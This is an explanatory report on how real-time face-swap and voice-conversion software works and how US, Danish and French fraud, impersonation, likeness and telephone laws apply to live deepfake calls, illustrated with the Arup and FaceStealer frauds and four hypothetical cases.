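# Regulating real-time face and voice conversion software

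## How software changes a face or voice during a call

Real-time face and voice conversion, or live conversion for short, uses software to change how a person looks or sounds during a call or live stream. A human always performs in real time, and a computer alters the picture or sound before it reaches the people at the other end. Live conversion takes two main forms. A face swap replaces the face in a video with another person's while keeping the performer's movements and expressions. Voice conversion changes whose voice listeners hear while keeping the speaker's words and timing.

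Legislators wrote most rules on synthetic media for recordings, which people can label before posting, report once they are online and ask a website to remove. Few of these steps are possible during a call. How far the law covers live conversion therefore depends a good deal on what the software does to each video frame and each short segment of sound, and on who can notice the change.

### The face

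A webcam delivers video as a series of still frames, commonly up to 30 a second, and live face-swapping software has to alter them about as fast as they arrive. The software first finds the face and locates points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then cuts out the area around those points and draws a mask, which is a map separating the face from the background.

The user supplies a picture of the person to imitate, and an encoder (a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers) extracts the features that distinguish that person's face. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on live face swapping, notes that early programs needed a separately trained model for every pair of faces. Later programs can work from a single photograph, such as a public profile picture.

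A second network then draws a new face from the performer's frame and the encoded identity. The new face has the features of the person in the photograph and the performer's expression, gaze, head angle and lighting. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that another network classifies as real, draw the face in one pass. Diffusion models and their relatives start from random noise and refine it over several passes. They tend to produce smoother, more realistic video but need far more computing.

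The program must also blend the new face into the old picture. For every point in the frame it computes

output = M × new face + (1 − M) × original frame

where M is 1 in the middle of the face and falls gradually to 0 outside it. (Luo and colleagues do this on a compressed version of the frame, not on the pixels, but the sum is the same.) Hair, shoulders, hands and room all remain the performer's own. An impostor with the wrong build or hairline still has a problem that the software does not solve.

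Finally, the altered video enters the call through a virtual camera, which is software that presents generated or altered video to a call program as if it came from a physical camera. The user picks it from the same menu as the built-in webcam. Many ordinary users have one installed, because streaming programs use virtual cameras to add captions and slides. *The enforced technical mandate*, a July 2026 law journal article by Romero-Moreno, distinguishes this kind of injection from the older trick of showing a mask or other physical fake to a real camera. Checks for masks do not detect injected video.

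Luo and colleagues timed several face-swapping systems on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. In the table, a higher likeness score means the output is closer to the imitated person's face.

| System | Type | Frames per second | Delay in seconds | Likeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InSwapper | GAN | 28.6 | 0.05 | 0.735 |
| BlendFace | GAN | 16.5 | 0.28 | 0.533 |
| StreamingSwap | diffusion-type | 21.2 | 1.78 | 0.577 |
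| DreamID-V | diffusion-type | 1.8 | 44.9 | 0.734 |

StreamingSwap, built by Luo and colleagues, keeps up with incoming video but shows each moment almost two seconds late, largely because it generates frames in chunks. A streamer's audience would not notice the delay, but someone asking a question on a video call would, because every answer would come after an odd pause. InSwapper's delay of a twentieth of a second is short enough for conversation. This fits Romero-Moreno's remark that GANs remain prevalent for live face swaps even though diffusion models have overtaken them for recorded video.

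That gap is closing quickly. Luo and colleagues started from DreamID-V, a 2026 model, and cut its delay from 45 seconds to under two. Part of the gain came from not redrawing the background. In a trial on DreamID-V, processing only 39% of the picture cut the computation from 8,900 to 2,200 trillion operations and largely preserved quality. Much of the rest came from using four refinement passes instead of the 25 used in the earlier training stage.

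These timings come from recorded clips of up to ten minutes, not from calls, and leave out the time needed to pass through a virtual camera. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) covers the whole process, though with only six people. Each person performed gestures on request, with and without a live face swap, and a checking program logged how long it took to accept each gesture. The median was 3.1 seconds for a real face, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for two open-source face-swap programs. Some of the extra time may come from the checking program taking longer to recognize gestures on a distorted face, so the difference is a rough upper estimate of the lag.

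In that experiment, delays were longest when people covered part of the face or made complex movements. Other faults depend on the method. Systems that process each frame separately tend to flicker. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, DreamID-V scored high on likeness but visibly changed the lighting and head pose, while InSwapper scored high but produced less realistic pictures. Diffusion-type systems can also get gradually worse as small errors in one chunk carry over into the next.

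Likeness is hard to train for. A face swap leaves most of the picture unchanged, so a model that copies the performer's face already gets nearly all of the picture right. Luo and colleagues found that the usual training error varied by less than 0.05 across test pairs whose likeness differed by more than 0.75. They added a penalty equal to 1 minus the similarity between the generated face and the intended one, as measured by a face-recognition network. Without the penalty, likeness fell from 0.573 to 0.241.

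### The voice

Voice conversion depends on separating what someone is saying from who is saying it. *Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, 2025) describes a system with a component for each. A content extractor captures what the speaker is saying, and a style encoder captures the qualities of the voice to imitate from a reference recording. A vocoder, the part that produces sound, then combines the two into new speech. The system processes speech in short chunks as it arrives, without waiting for the sentence to end. It is also "zero-shot", meaning that it can imitate a speaker who was not in its training data.

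The separation of a speaker's words from their voice is never complete. Traces of the original voice can remain in the result, a fault engineers call timbre leakage (timbre is the quality by which people recognise a voice). *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists leakage and lost naturalness as common faults of live systems, and drops the explicit separation. Instead, an existing converter produces artificial training pairs, and a new model trained on them converts one voice directly into the other. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converts the voice in a single step inside the compact code that a neural audio compressor uses, and smooths the joins where chunks of audio overlap.

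Voice conversion can delay speech by only a fraction of a second. *SynthVC*, by Guo and colleagues, reports an end-to-end delay of 77.1 milliseconds. *MeanVC* (2025) gives the real-time factor of each stage, which is computing time divided by the length of the audio. A system with a total factor under 1 can keep up with the speaker. The factor is 0.120 for the speech recogniser that extracts the content, 0.136 for the conversion and 0.066 for the vocoder, for a total of 0.322. The system collects 160 milliseconds of speech and spends 0.322 × 160 ≈ 51.5 milliseconds processing it, so it runs about 211.5 milliseconds behind the speaker. *Zero-VC* (2026) converts speech without waiting to hear what comes next, and reports a real-time factor of 0.063. Its comparison of delays leaves out computing time because the rival systems are closed-source, so those figures cannot be ranked against the delays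 of the other two systems.

Voice conversion doesn't need a graphics card. *MeanVC* and *Zero-VC* both ran on server processors with capacity to spare, and *MeanVC* used only a single core. A recent laptop could probably run either system. Voice conversion therefore takes much less computing power than a good face swap, and it is all an impostor needs on an ordinary phone call.

Background noise makes voice conversion harder. In *MeanVC*'s test recordings, speech recognition got 0.37% of characters wrong in clean speech and 2.92% in noisy speech, before any conversion. A system that relies on a recogniser to work out the words starts with those mistakes. Converting the face and voice together is also harder, because two programs with different delays drift out of sync. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not match the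 speech, and in which a cough or sneeze is heard but not seen.

### What changes when the performance is live

With live conversion, the operator can answer questions, calm doubts or change a story that isn't working. This is the main advantage it gives a fraudster over a clip recorded in advance. It also takes labour, since each conversation occupies an operator who has to act the part.

The only person watching a private call may be the target the fake is meant to convince, whereas thousands of viewers might recognise a fake on a public website and report it to a moderator, who can then examine it. The altered video also doesn't have to be stored. Unless a participant records the call, the video is gone once it has been shown, and investigators have only the target's memory, some account details and a payment trail.

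If an employee sends money or gives out a password during a call, the harm is done by the time the call ends. Removing content afterward is too late to prevent it, even if there is content to remove. A public live stream is a partial exception, because it has many viewers and the platform often keeps a replay.

### Live meetings with recorded faces

Some deceptive meetings do not involve live conversion, probably including the best-known case. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video conference with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million), and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

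Police said the fraudsters made their videos in advance, although commentators often treat the case as the model of live impersonation. At a briefing that February, Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said that everyone in the meeting except the victim was an imitation built from public video and audio, and that the prepared videos involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). In June 2024, the Hong Kong government said in an official reply that police believed the meeting was a recording and that there had been no interaction. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports the same account from the city's security chief.

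After the supposed finance chief ended the meeting under a pretext, the payment instructions came by instant message, according to China Daily (2024). The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that, according to police, the fraudsters also held one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff, but does not specify whether those were live. All of these accounts rely on a single police investigation, and in June police were still describing what they believed had happened. On the evidence so far, the group meeting that made the case famous involved no live conversion, but it is unclear whether the one-to-one calls did.

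A larger scheme uses almost no synthetic faces. On 12 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert, *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), about a campaign it calls FaceStealer. The hackers take over someone's account on Telegram or a similar service and invite that person's contacts to a video meeting. The link leads to a copy of Zoom or Teams on a server the hackers control. There the target sees real webcam footage of the account's owner, which the hackers secretly recorded when they attacked that person.

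No conversation takes place on camera. The hackers send a chat message in the familiar person's name, saying that there is a problem with the target's audio, and offer a fix that installs malware. Meanwhile, the fake meeting page records the target's webcam, and the hackers use the footage to impersonate the target in the next round. The FBI has seized more than 900 such videos and puts the thefts at over $400 million in 18 months. The Justice Department (2026) announced on the same day that it had seized cloud infrastructure behind the scheme, and called the campaign "Super Intelligence-Enabled", using the US government's current term for AI. But according to the alert, the scheme still relies "overwhelmingly" on real footage, and AI-made videos of well-known cryptocurrency figures are an emerging addition.

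In both frauds, the fraudsters used the picture to gain trust and text to communicate, so they avoided the hard part of live conversion. The FBI observes that a fake only has to pass as webcam video, which is not a high standard. FaceStealer is the harder of the two cases to regulate. A duty to label AI-made content would not cover it, because most of the footage is authentic and the fraudsters lie about when it was filmed and who is now typing.

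### What the FBI's loss figures count

The closest thing to an official US measure of AI-assisted fraud comes from complaints the public files with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. For 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints as "AI related", with losses of $893,346,472, or about 2% of all complaints that year and 4% of all reported losses.

The label covers any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, and does not separate calls from emails or live performances from clips. It includes victims who exchanged messages with a chatbot and, as the definition is worded, apparently those who put money into a bogus AI trading product. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the total. The FBI's description of it focuses on machine-written conversations and videos of celebrities or executives, though it also mentions fake endorsements in video calls. Business email compromise,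 the category closest to the Arup fraud, accounts for 135 complaints and about $30 million, out of more than $3 billion lost to that crime overall. The listed crime types add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints.

The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved, and someone completely fooled by a converted voice would have no reason to mention it. Conversely, a FaceStealer victim who watched a real recording might well report a deepfake. The $893 million therefore cannot be used as an estimate of losses from live conversion, or even as an upper limit on them.

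### Lawful uses

The same technology has ordinary uses, several of which try to preserve the speaker's identity. Accent conversion changes a speaker's pronunciation while aiming to keep the voice recognisably theirs. Call centres are the obvious customers, since agents and callers often learned English in different countries. Live translation software recognises speech in one language, translates it and speaks the result, sometimes in a copy of the speaker's voice. Strictly, this is not voice conversion, because the words and timing change, but a listener may find it hard to tell the difference.

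People who have lost their speech, or are losing it, can use a synthetic voice modelled on earlier recordings of themselves. Some type, and a program speaks the words. Others talk as best they can while software makes their speech clearer.

Entertainers use live conversion for parody, characters and drama. Luo and colleagues list film production and live streaming among the uses of their system, and Zhang and colleagues list communications and entertainment. Anonymity is another lawful purpose, for example for a journalist's source on a call or a player who is abused whenever other players hear her voice. Nearly the same tools are used to hide an identity and to imitate one. *Zero-VC* builds its converter on speaker anonymisation, which removes a speaker's identity from speech, and then gives the speech someone else's identity. A rule that bans the capability would therefore remove the tools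 for both hiding and imitating.

### Four test cases

Four situations bring out where legal rules on live conversion agree and where they come apart.

- Case A: a fraudster joins a video call with one employee in a finance department, wearing the face and voice of the employee's manager, and asks for an urgent transfer. The manager knows nothing about it. Nobody records the call, and the employee sends the money before it ends.
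- Case B: a call-centre agent speaks to a customer through accent-conversion software that the employer has installed. The agent is honest about the company and the product. Nobody tells the customer about the software. Sometimes the customer has rung the centre, and sometimes the centre has rung the customer.
- Case C: a streamer wears a living celebrity's face in front of a public audience and earns money from the broadcast. The celebrity has not agreed. Some viewers take it as a joke and others believe it, and the streaming platform keeps a replay.
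- Case D: a person with a speech disability makes phone calls in a synthetic version of their own voice. They may speak through the software or type what they want it to say. They are exactly who they claim to be, though the voice on the line comes from a machine.

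## Fraud, impersonation and likeness laws against the person on the call

The fraudster in case A gets money by lying about who is calling. This was a crime long before software could change a face, and in the United States the usual federal charge would be wire fraud. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, a falsehood that would matter to the victim's decision, and a transmission across state or national borders that helps carry out the scheme.

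The federal wire fraud statute covers "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds", so a converted face or voice on a live call counts even if nobody records it. The person shown on screen does not have to be real. The scheme does not have to succeed either, because the crime is complete once the fraudster sends a transmission meant to advance it. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. If the impostor and the person they deceive are in the same state, prosecutors may have to show that the video service carried the call through another state.

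Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the statute protects only traditional property interests, which do not include a person's interest in having accurate information for an economic decision. Someone who impersonates a colleague on a call to humiliate him does not commit wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court held that a person who lies to bring about a transaction can be guilty even without meaning to cause the other side a financial loss. In case C, a streamer who sold subscriptions by pretending to be the celebrity could therefore be guilty even if subscribers got the show they paid for, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the streamer meant to deceive them and that the identity mattered to them.

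### Identity theft and the copied voice

Section 1028A of the federal criminal code, which covers aggravated identity theft, adds a mandatory two years to the sentence for certain felonies, including wire fraud. It applies when the offender knowingly uses another person's "means of identification" without lawful authority during and in relation to the felony. The offender must know that the identity belongs to a real person, so using an invented face does not qualify.

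The Supreme Court narrowed the offence in *Dubin v. United States* (2023). David Dubin had overbilled Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, by overstating the qualifications of the employee who tested a patient. Prosecutors added a charge of identity theft because the bill contained the patient's Medicaid number. The Court rejected the charge, holding that the misuse of the identity must be at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal. In a fraud case, that means deceit about who is involved rather than how or when someone provided a service. Live impersonation easily meets this test because the lie is about who is speaking.

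It is less clear whether a copied voice is a means of identification. The definition begins with "any name or number" that can identify a specific individual, and its examples include "unique biometric data, such as fingerprint, voice print, retina or iris image". A prosecutor could argue that a converted voice good enough to pass a bank's speaker check presents the customer's voice print to the bank. The defence would answer that a voice print is a measurement taken from a voice, and that an employee who recognises the boss's voice on a call takes no such measurement.

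The prosecutor has a better argument based on how the software works. Its encoders extract lists of numbers from a photograph or voice sample, and recognition systems identify people by comparing similar lists. So the software arguably uses a number that can identify a specific individual, even if nobody on the call sees it. This argument fits the wording of the definition, but it would be new to most courts.

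In case A, prosecutors can avoid the question because the fraudster will almost certainly join under the manager's name or answer to it, and a name is clearly a means of identification. The voice matters only when a caller relies on it alone to be recognized, as in a call that opens with "Grandma, it's me".

### Pretending to be an official or another internet user

A separate federal offence, section 912, protects the authority of the US government. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *24.9 False Impersonation of Federal Officer or Employee (18 U.S.C. § 912)* requires proof that the defendant falsely pretended to be a federal officer or employee, and either acted as one or demanded or obtained something of value in that role. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1470. False Personation*, an archived manual for prosecutors, treats these two kinds of conduct as distinct offences and notes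 that spoken claims can be enough. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

The offence does not require a recording, publication or the imitation of a real person. A caller who invents an FBI agent and gives him a generated face commits it, as does one who copies a serving agent. Acting in the role is enough, even if the caller never asks for money. But the role must be that of a federal officer, so the offence does not cover impersonating the manager in case A or the celebrity in case C unless they work for the federal government.

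State impersonation laws cover the impersonation of ordinary people. California Penal Code section 528.5, in force since 2011, makes it an offence to knowingly and credibly impersonate another actual person without consent on a website or "by other electronic means". The purpose must be to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if another person would reasonably believe it, or did reasonably believe it. The penalty is up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, and anyone who suffers damage or loss can also sue.

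Legislators wrote the law with fake email accounts and social media profiles in mind, but its wording suits live conversion better than much of what states have passed since. It doesn't require a recording or an audience of more than one person. It also covers impersonation for the purpose of causing harm, and the harm need not be financial.

### The state deepfake offences of 2025

New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania created offences in 2025 aimed at AI-made likenesses. The table sets out four elements that determine whether each offence applies to a call.

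| State | Recording | Audience | Purpose | Person imitated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania | Required for a voice, not for a face | Must "distribute"; no minimum number | To defraud or injure, or to help someone else do so | Actual and identifiable |
| New Jersey | Probably not required | None; using the fake is enough | To attempt or further any crime or offence | A person who did not do or say what the fake shows |
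| Washington | Required for a voice, not for a face | Must "distribute"; no minimum number | To defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or another unlawful purpose | Actual and identifiable |

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) defines a forged digital likeness as a computer-generated "visual representation" of a person or an "audio recording" of the person's voice. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025) uses the same two phrases and defines a visual representation as any pictorial or motion picture representation "regardless of the media used". That definition easily covers a live face swap, but "audio recording" is a poor fit for a voice converted during a phone call that nobody records.

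This makes it unclear whether the Pennsylvania law covers the scam it was supposed to stop. Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Digital Forgery Law Targets AI Scams and Financial Exploitation* (2025) gives the example of faking a grandchild's voice to trick older people into sending money. A voicemail or prepared clip is a recording. If the fraudster instead talks to the grandparent live through voice conversion, a prosecutor would have to argue that the software makes recordings because it briefly holds each chunk of speech before changing it. A court might accept this, given the legislature's aim. But courts tend to read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, and few people would call a fraction of a second of buffered sound a recording. Replacing "audio recording" with "audio representation" in the statute would settle the question.

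Neither text defines "distribute", so a defendant could argue that showing a face to one person on a private call is not distribution. The argument seems weak, because both offences cover an intent to defraud and fraud usually targets few people.

Washington's definition also requires that the likeness be "indistinguishable" from a genuine one and likely to deceive a reasonable person. Live face swaps may not meet the first test because they still flicker or get the lighting wrong, and someone who examined a recording of the call frame by frame might well notice. Pennsylvania requires only that the fake closely resemble a genuine likeness. It also gives a defence to anyone who took reasonable steps to notify viewers or listeners that the likeness was not genuine.

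New Jersey's law avoids most of these problems. The definition in the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40* covers video and sound recordings, electronic images, and any "technological representation of speech or conduct" substantially derived from them. A swapped face on a screen is an electronic image, and a converted voice is arguably derived from the sample recording that the software imitates. The offence covers anyone who "uses" such material to further a crime, so the fraudster does not have to publish anything.

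New Jersey's definition covers a fake only if its production depends largely on technology rather than on a performer's own skill at mimicry, so it excludes an impressionist who uses no software. This exclusion seems especially relevant to live conversion, where software supplies the face and timbre while a human supplies the manner, wording and improvised answers. In case A, technology's contribution is surely substantial, because the employee would not mistake the performer's own face for the manager's. A gifted mimic who uses a little software to lower the pitch of his voice would have a better defence.

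The penalties differ widely. In Washington the offence is a gross misdemeanour, which carries less than a year in jail. Pennsylvania also treats it as a misdemeanour, but raises it to a third-degree felony when it is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal. Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability* (2025) gives 5 September 2025 as the date that law took effect. In New Jersey the main offence carries up to five years in prison, according to Fortune's *Creating and sharing deepfakes through tools such as OpenAI* (2025), and a fine of up to $30,000. The sentence must run consecutively with any sentence for the underlying crime. New Jersey victims can sue without waiting for a conviction and recover at least $1,000 for each knowing or reckless violation.

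### The FTC rule against impersonators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a civil rule that took effect in April 2024. It forbids anyone, in or affecting commerce, to pose falsely as a government, a business or an officer of either, or to misrepresent an affiliation with one. The falsehood must be material, meaning likely to affect what people do. "Officer" includes employees and agents, so the false manager in case A breaks the rule even though he imitates an individual.

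The FTC can ask a federal court to order refunds, and can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (the 2025 figure) from offenders who knew or should have known they were breaking the rule. It cannot imprison anyone. The rule applies equally to a live voice, a clip and a letter.

The FTC's impersonation rule covers a caller who poses as a bank's fraud department, but not one who poses as the customer's grandson. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI-made deepfakes as a reason, and to some suppliers of the means of impersonation. This was still a proposal in 2025. Unless the FTC adopts it, the agency has to rely on its general power against deceptive practices to pursue romance scams and family-emergency calls. Unlike the rule, that power does not carry civil penalties for a first offence.

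### Civil rights in a face or voice

Fraud law protects the person an impostor deceives, while likeness rights let the person whose face or voice was taken sue without proving that anyone lost money. In the United States, likeness rights vary by state. Washington updated its law in 2026 to cover forged digital likenesses, effective 11 June 2026 (BillSponsor, *Washington Senate Bill 5886*). According to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026), the amendment raises the potential civil penalty from $1,500 to $3,000 and adds damages for suffering, humiliation and injury to reputation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill in Congress take a similar approach and also address suppliers of the tools.

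Denmark's proposed law has drawn the most attention in Europe. Nine parties agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025, and the Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* was to apply from 1 July 2026, but no law had passed by then. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that Denmark introduced a bill on 8 October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

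The draft's central provision, section 73a, forbids making realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics available to the general public without that person's consent. These include appearance, voice and movements. The provision protects everyone, including foreigners, until 50 years after the year of their death. It requires no intent, so someone who shares an imitation carelessly is also liable. Violating it is not a crime, but the person imitated can claim compensation and use the provision to make platforms remove the imitation under the EU's Digital Services Act.

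An imitation is "realistic" if it is likely to be confused with the real person. Giving a singer's face neon green skin would probably take the imitation outside the rule, but adding discreet elf ears might not. An imitation clearly presented as digital will normally be outside it too. The draft exempts satire and parody unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers the rights or essential interests of others, and Euronews describes the same exemption in the October bill.

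Section 73a works well for case C. The audience is public and the provision doesn't require a recording, so the celebrity can object to the live broadcast as well as the replay. The streamer's best defence is parody, and its strength would depend on how obvious the joke was. Case A is outside section 73a because the fraudster shows the manager's face to only one employee. The ministry designed the provision to get content taken off platforms, and a private call leaves no content to remove.

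The draft puts these rights in copyright law on the ground that copyright already regulates much of the material from which people make imitations. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro of Pompeu Fabra University examine that choice critically in *Copyright or personality rights* (2026). Danish law has an older alternative, an unwritten principle that nobody may use a person's image commercially without consent. The draft traces it to a 1965 Supreme Court judgment concerning the actor Buster Larsen. A streamer who earns money from a celebrity's face appears to breach that principle already. Germany's Art Copyright Act of 1907 requires consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays a person's portrait, so it too is of little use against a face that appears only in a private call.

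Denmark's Criminal Code is more useful there. Section 264e punishes anyone who, without justification, uses information about another person, such as a name or image, to impersonate that person improperly. The penalty is a fine or up to six months in prison. This part of the section does not require publication or gain, so it seems to fit case A. But the injured person normally has to bring the case, so the manager would normally have to pursue a stranger whose real face nobody saw. Public prosecution is possible on request in some circumstances.

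### Cases A and C compared

The table assumes in each row that the law in question applies to the place and people involved.

| Law | Case A: false manager on a private call | Case C: streamer with a celebrity's face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wire fraud | Yes | Only if the streamer uses the false identity to get money from viewers |
| Aggravated identity theft | Yes, through the manager's name; voice alone is uncertain | Only alongside wire fraud or another listed felony |
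| Posing as a federal officer | No | No |
| California impersonation offence | Yes | Only with a purpose to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud |
| Pennsylvania and Washington deepfake offences | Yes for the face; doubtful for the voice | Only with a fraudulent or other harmful purpose |
| New Jersey deepfake offence | Yes | Only if it furthers another crime or offence |
| FTC rule | Yes | No, unless the streamer also claims a false link to a business or government |
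| Danish draft, section 73a | No | Yes, unless parody or a clear notice takes it outside |
| Danish Criminal Code, section 264e | Probably | Possibly, if the impersonation is improper |

Several criminal offences cover case A, but likeness law hardly applies to it. Case C mostly falls under likeness law rather than criminal law, because the streamer may have no dishonest purpose and the celebrity's complaint is about consent.

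### Whether fraud law is enough

There is a good argument that legislators did not need to write deepfake offences. Wire fraud already covers live conversion and carries a heavier maximum sentence than any of the three state laws. It does not depend on whether a sound is a "recording" or a picture is "indistinguishable" from a real one, and it will not need amending when the software changes. It also needs no list of exemptions to protect honest users, such as the call-centre agent in case B and the disabled speaker in case D, who deceive nobody about who they are or what they want. Under a deepfake offence, the prosecutor must also prove that the face or voice was synthetic, which may be difficult when nobody recorded the call.

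New Jersey's legislature reasoned in its findings that the technology amplifies the harm of the underlying crime, so using it deserves additional punishment. This is an argument for harsher sentences, and it would not help anyone whom fraud law leaves unprotected.

A stronger reply is that fraud law usually comes into play after the loss. The fraudster in case A is legally guilty before the employee sends any money, but in practice the company learns of the crime after the transfer, and a longer sentence would not recover the money. Deepfake offences have the same weakness because they also depend on the victim noticing and reporting the call. The delay is therefore a reason to place duties on banks and call services more than to create another crime.

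The other gap is impersonation without financial gain, where fraud law does fall short. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had until recently been Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller asked politically loaded questions, and Cardin's staff ended the call. The caller had not asked for money, so wire fraud would be hard to establish. Section 912 does not cover impersonating a foreign minister. New Jersey's offence would require that the call furthered another crime, and Pennsylvania's would require an intent to defraud or injure. A charge under a statute like California's would require proof of a purpose to harm, and the caller might have wanted only information or a clip to mock.

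American legislators cannot close this gap by banning all pretence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours because a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely by being false. This helps explain why the state offences all require a harmful or unlawful purpose.

France has gone further by amending its Criminal Code to cover algorithmically generated likenesses, according to IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service on intellectual property. Article 226-8 now punishes anyone who, without the person's consent, brings such an image or voice to the knowledge of the public "or of a third party", unless its artificial origin is obvious or expressly stated. The offence does not require financial gain or a purpose to harm. A private call should qualify as soon as one employee sees the manager's faked face.

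## US telephone rules on artificial voices, applied to a live speaker

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main US law on unwanted calls, depends on how the caller makes the call and whether the recipient agreed to it. Unlike fraud and impersonation laws, it does not require the caller to lie, so it can apply to the honest agent in case B and the disabled speaker in case D as well as to a fraudster.

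Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act mainly to stop machines from dialling people's homes and playing recordings. Its restrictions apply to any call that uses "an artificial or prerecorded voice", but it does not define those words. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (FCC 24-17) that AI-generated voices are artificial. The ruling did not directly address a person speaking live through voice conversion software.

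### What the Act covers

The TCPA restricts calls that use an automatic dialling system and calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. A caller who uses an artificial voice can therefore break the law even if they dial a single number by hand. The voice restriction covers calls to mobile numbers, home landlines and a few special lines, such as emergency numbers and hospital rooms, but not ordinary office landlines. It applies only to outgoing calls, so a company may answer its own phone in any voice.

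Except in an emergency or when an exemption applies, the caller needs the "prior express consent" of the person called. For sales calls, FCC rules require written consent in an agreement disclosing that the customer should expect artificial or prerecorded voices. For other calls, the consent can be oral. The FCC has long treated a customer who gives a company a phone number as agreeing to related calls at that number.

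The FCC's August 2024 proposal of the same title describes two kinds of exemption the agency can make. For home landlines, the agency can exempt non-commercial calls, and commercial calls that carry no advertising and do not harm privacy. For mobiles, it can exempt only calls that are free to the recipient. A 2019 amendment requires the FCC to limit how many exempt calls a caller may make to the same person.

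| Call in an artificial voice | Consent the caller needs |
| --- | --- |
| Sales call to a mobile or home landline | Written |
| Other call to a mobile | Oral or written |
| Call without advertising to a home landline | None for up to three calls in 30 days |
| Emergency call | None |
| Call to an ordinary office landline | None |
| Call that the customer places to the company | None |

In most cases the caller must also state at the start who is responsible for the call and give a phone number. Sales calls must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

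Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater. A court can triple the award if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly, so awards usually range from $500 to $1,500 a call. The FCC (2024) said in a press release on its ruling that it can also fine robocallers and act against phone companies that carry their calls. State attorneys general can sue too.

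### Is a live speaker's converted voice artificial?

The FCC wrote in its ruling that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". That reasoning is hard to apply to live conversion, where a person is speaking. The fraudster in case A chooses every word and says it aloud, and the software changes only whose voice the listener hears.

Someone suing over such a call would first argue that "artificial" in the Act describes the voice, not the speaker or the words, just as an artificial leg is still artificial when a person walks on it. The FCC also applied its ruling to technology that copies a real person's voice from a sample so that the person appears to be talking, which describes voice conversion from a reference recording very well. The reason for requiring consent applies too. The FCC was worried that a cloned voice could persuade people that a relative or someone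 else they trust needs their help, and a human operator who can answer questions makes that more likely.

The plaintiff could also rely on an earlier FCC decision on soundboards. A soundboard is a program that lets a call-centre agent play short recorded clips, chosen to suit what the customer has just said. NorthStar Alarm and Yodel Technologies asked the FCC to rule that such calls did not need consent, because a live agent controlled them throughout. The agency refused in 2020, in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions*. A federal court in Oklahoma had held in 2019, in *Braver v. NorthStar*, that Yodel's soundboard calls required consent, as the National Consumer Law Center noted in its comments opposing Yodel's petition.

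In its 2024 ruling, the FCC extended the soundboard reasoning to AI and refused to exempt technology claimed to provide "the equivalent of a live agent". *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), a post on the law blog Inside Global Tech, interprets the ruling to mean that the restrictions apply even if a live agent controls the artificial voice.

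The caller has a good answer to the soundboard argument. Soundboard clips are prerecorded, which the Act expressly covers, and the agent plays them by pressing keys instead of speaking. The FCC also refused to exempt substitutes for a live agent, but a person speaking through a converter is a live agent. In a summary on JD Supra, a law firm likewise concludes from the ruling that what matters is whether a real person is speaking in real time.

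The Act's purpose also helps the caller. Congress was concerned with the nuisance of automated calls, which a machine can make by the thousand, while a person using voice conversion can talk to only one customer at a time. For home landlines, the caller can also point to the text, which restricts using an artificial voice "to deliver a message", an odd description of a two-way conversation. The restriction on calls to mobiles does not contain those words.

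Treating all computer-made sound as artificial would also mean that almost every mobile call required consent under the Act. Mobile phones commonly send speech as a compact set of numbers describing it, and the receiving phone rebuilds the sound from them. The obvious way to avoid requiring consent for these calls is to distinguish software that tries to reproduce the speaker's voice from software that replaces it. That test would treat a voice converted into someone else's as artificial but not a compressed one, though it doesn't clearly classify accent conversion.

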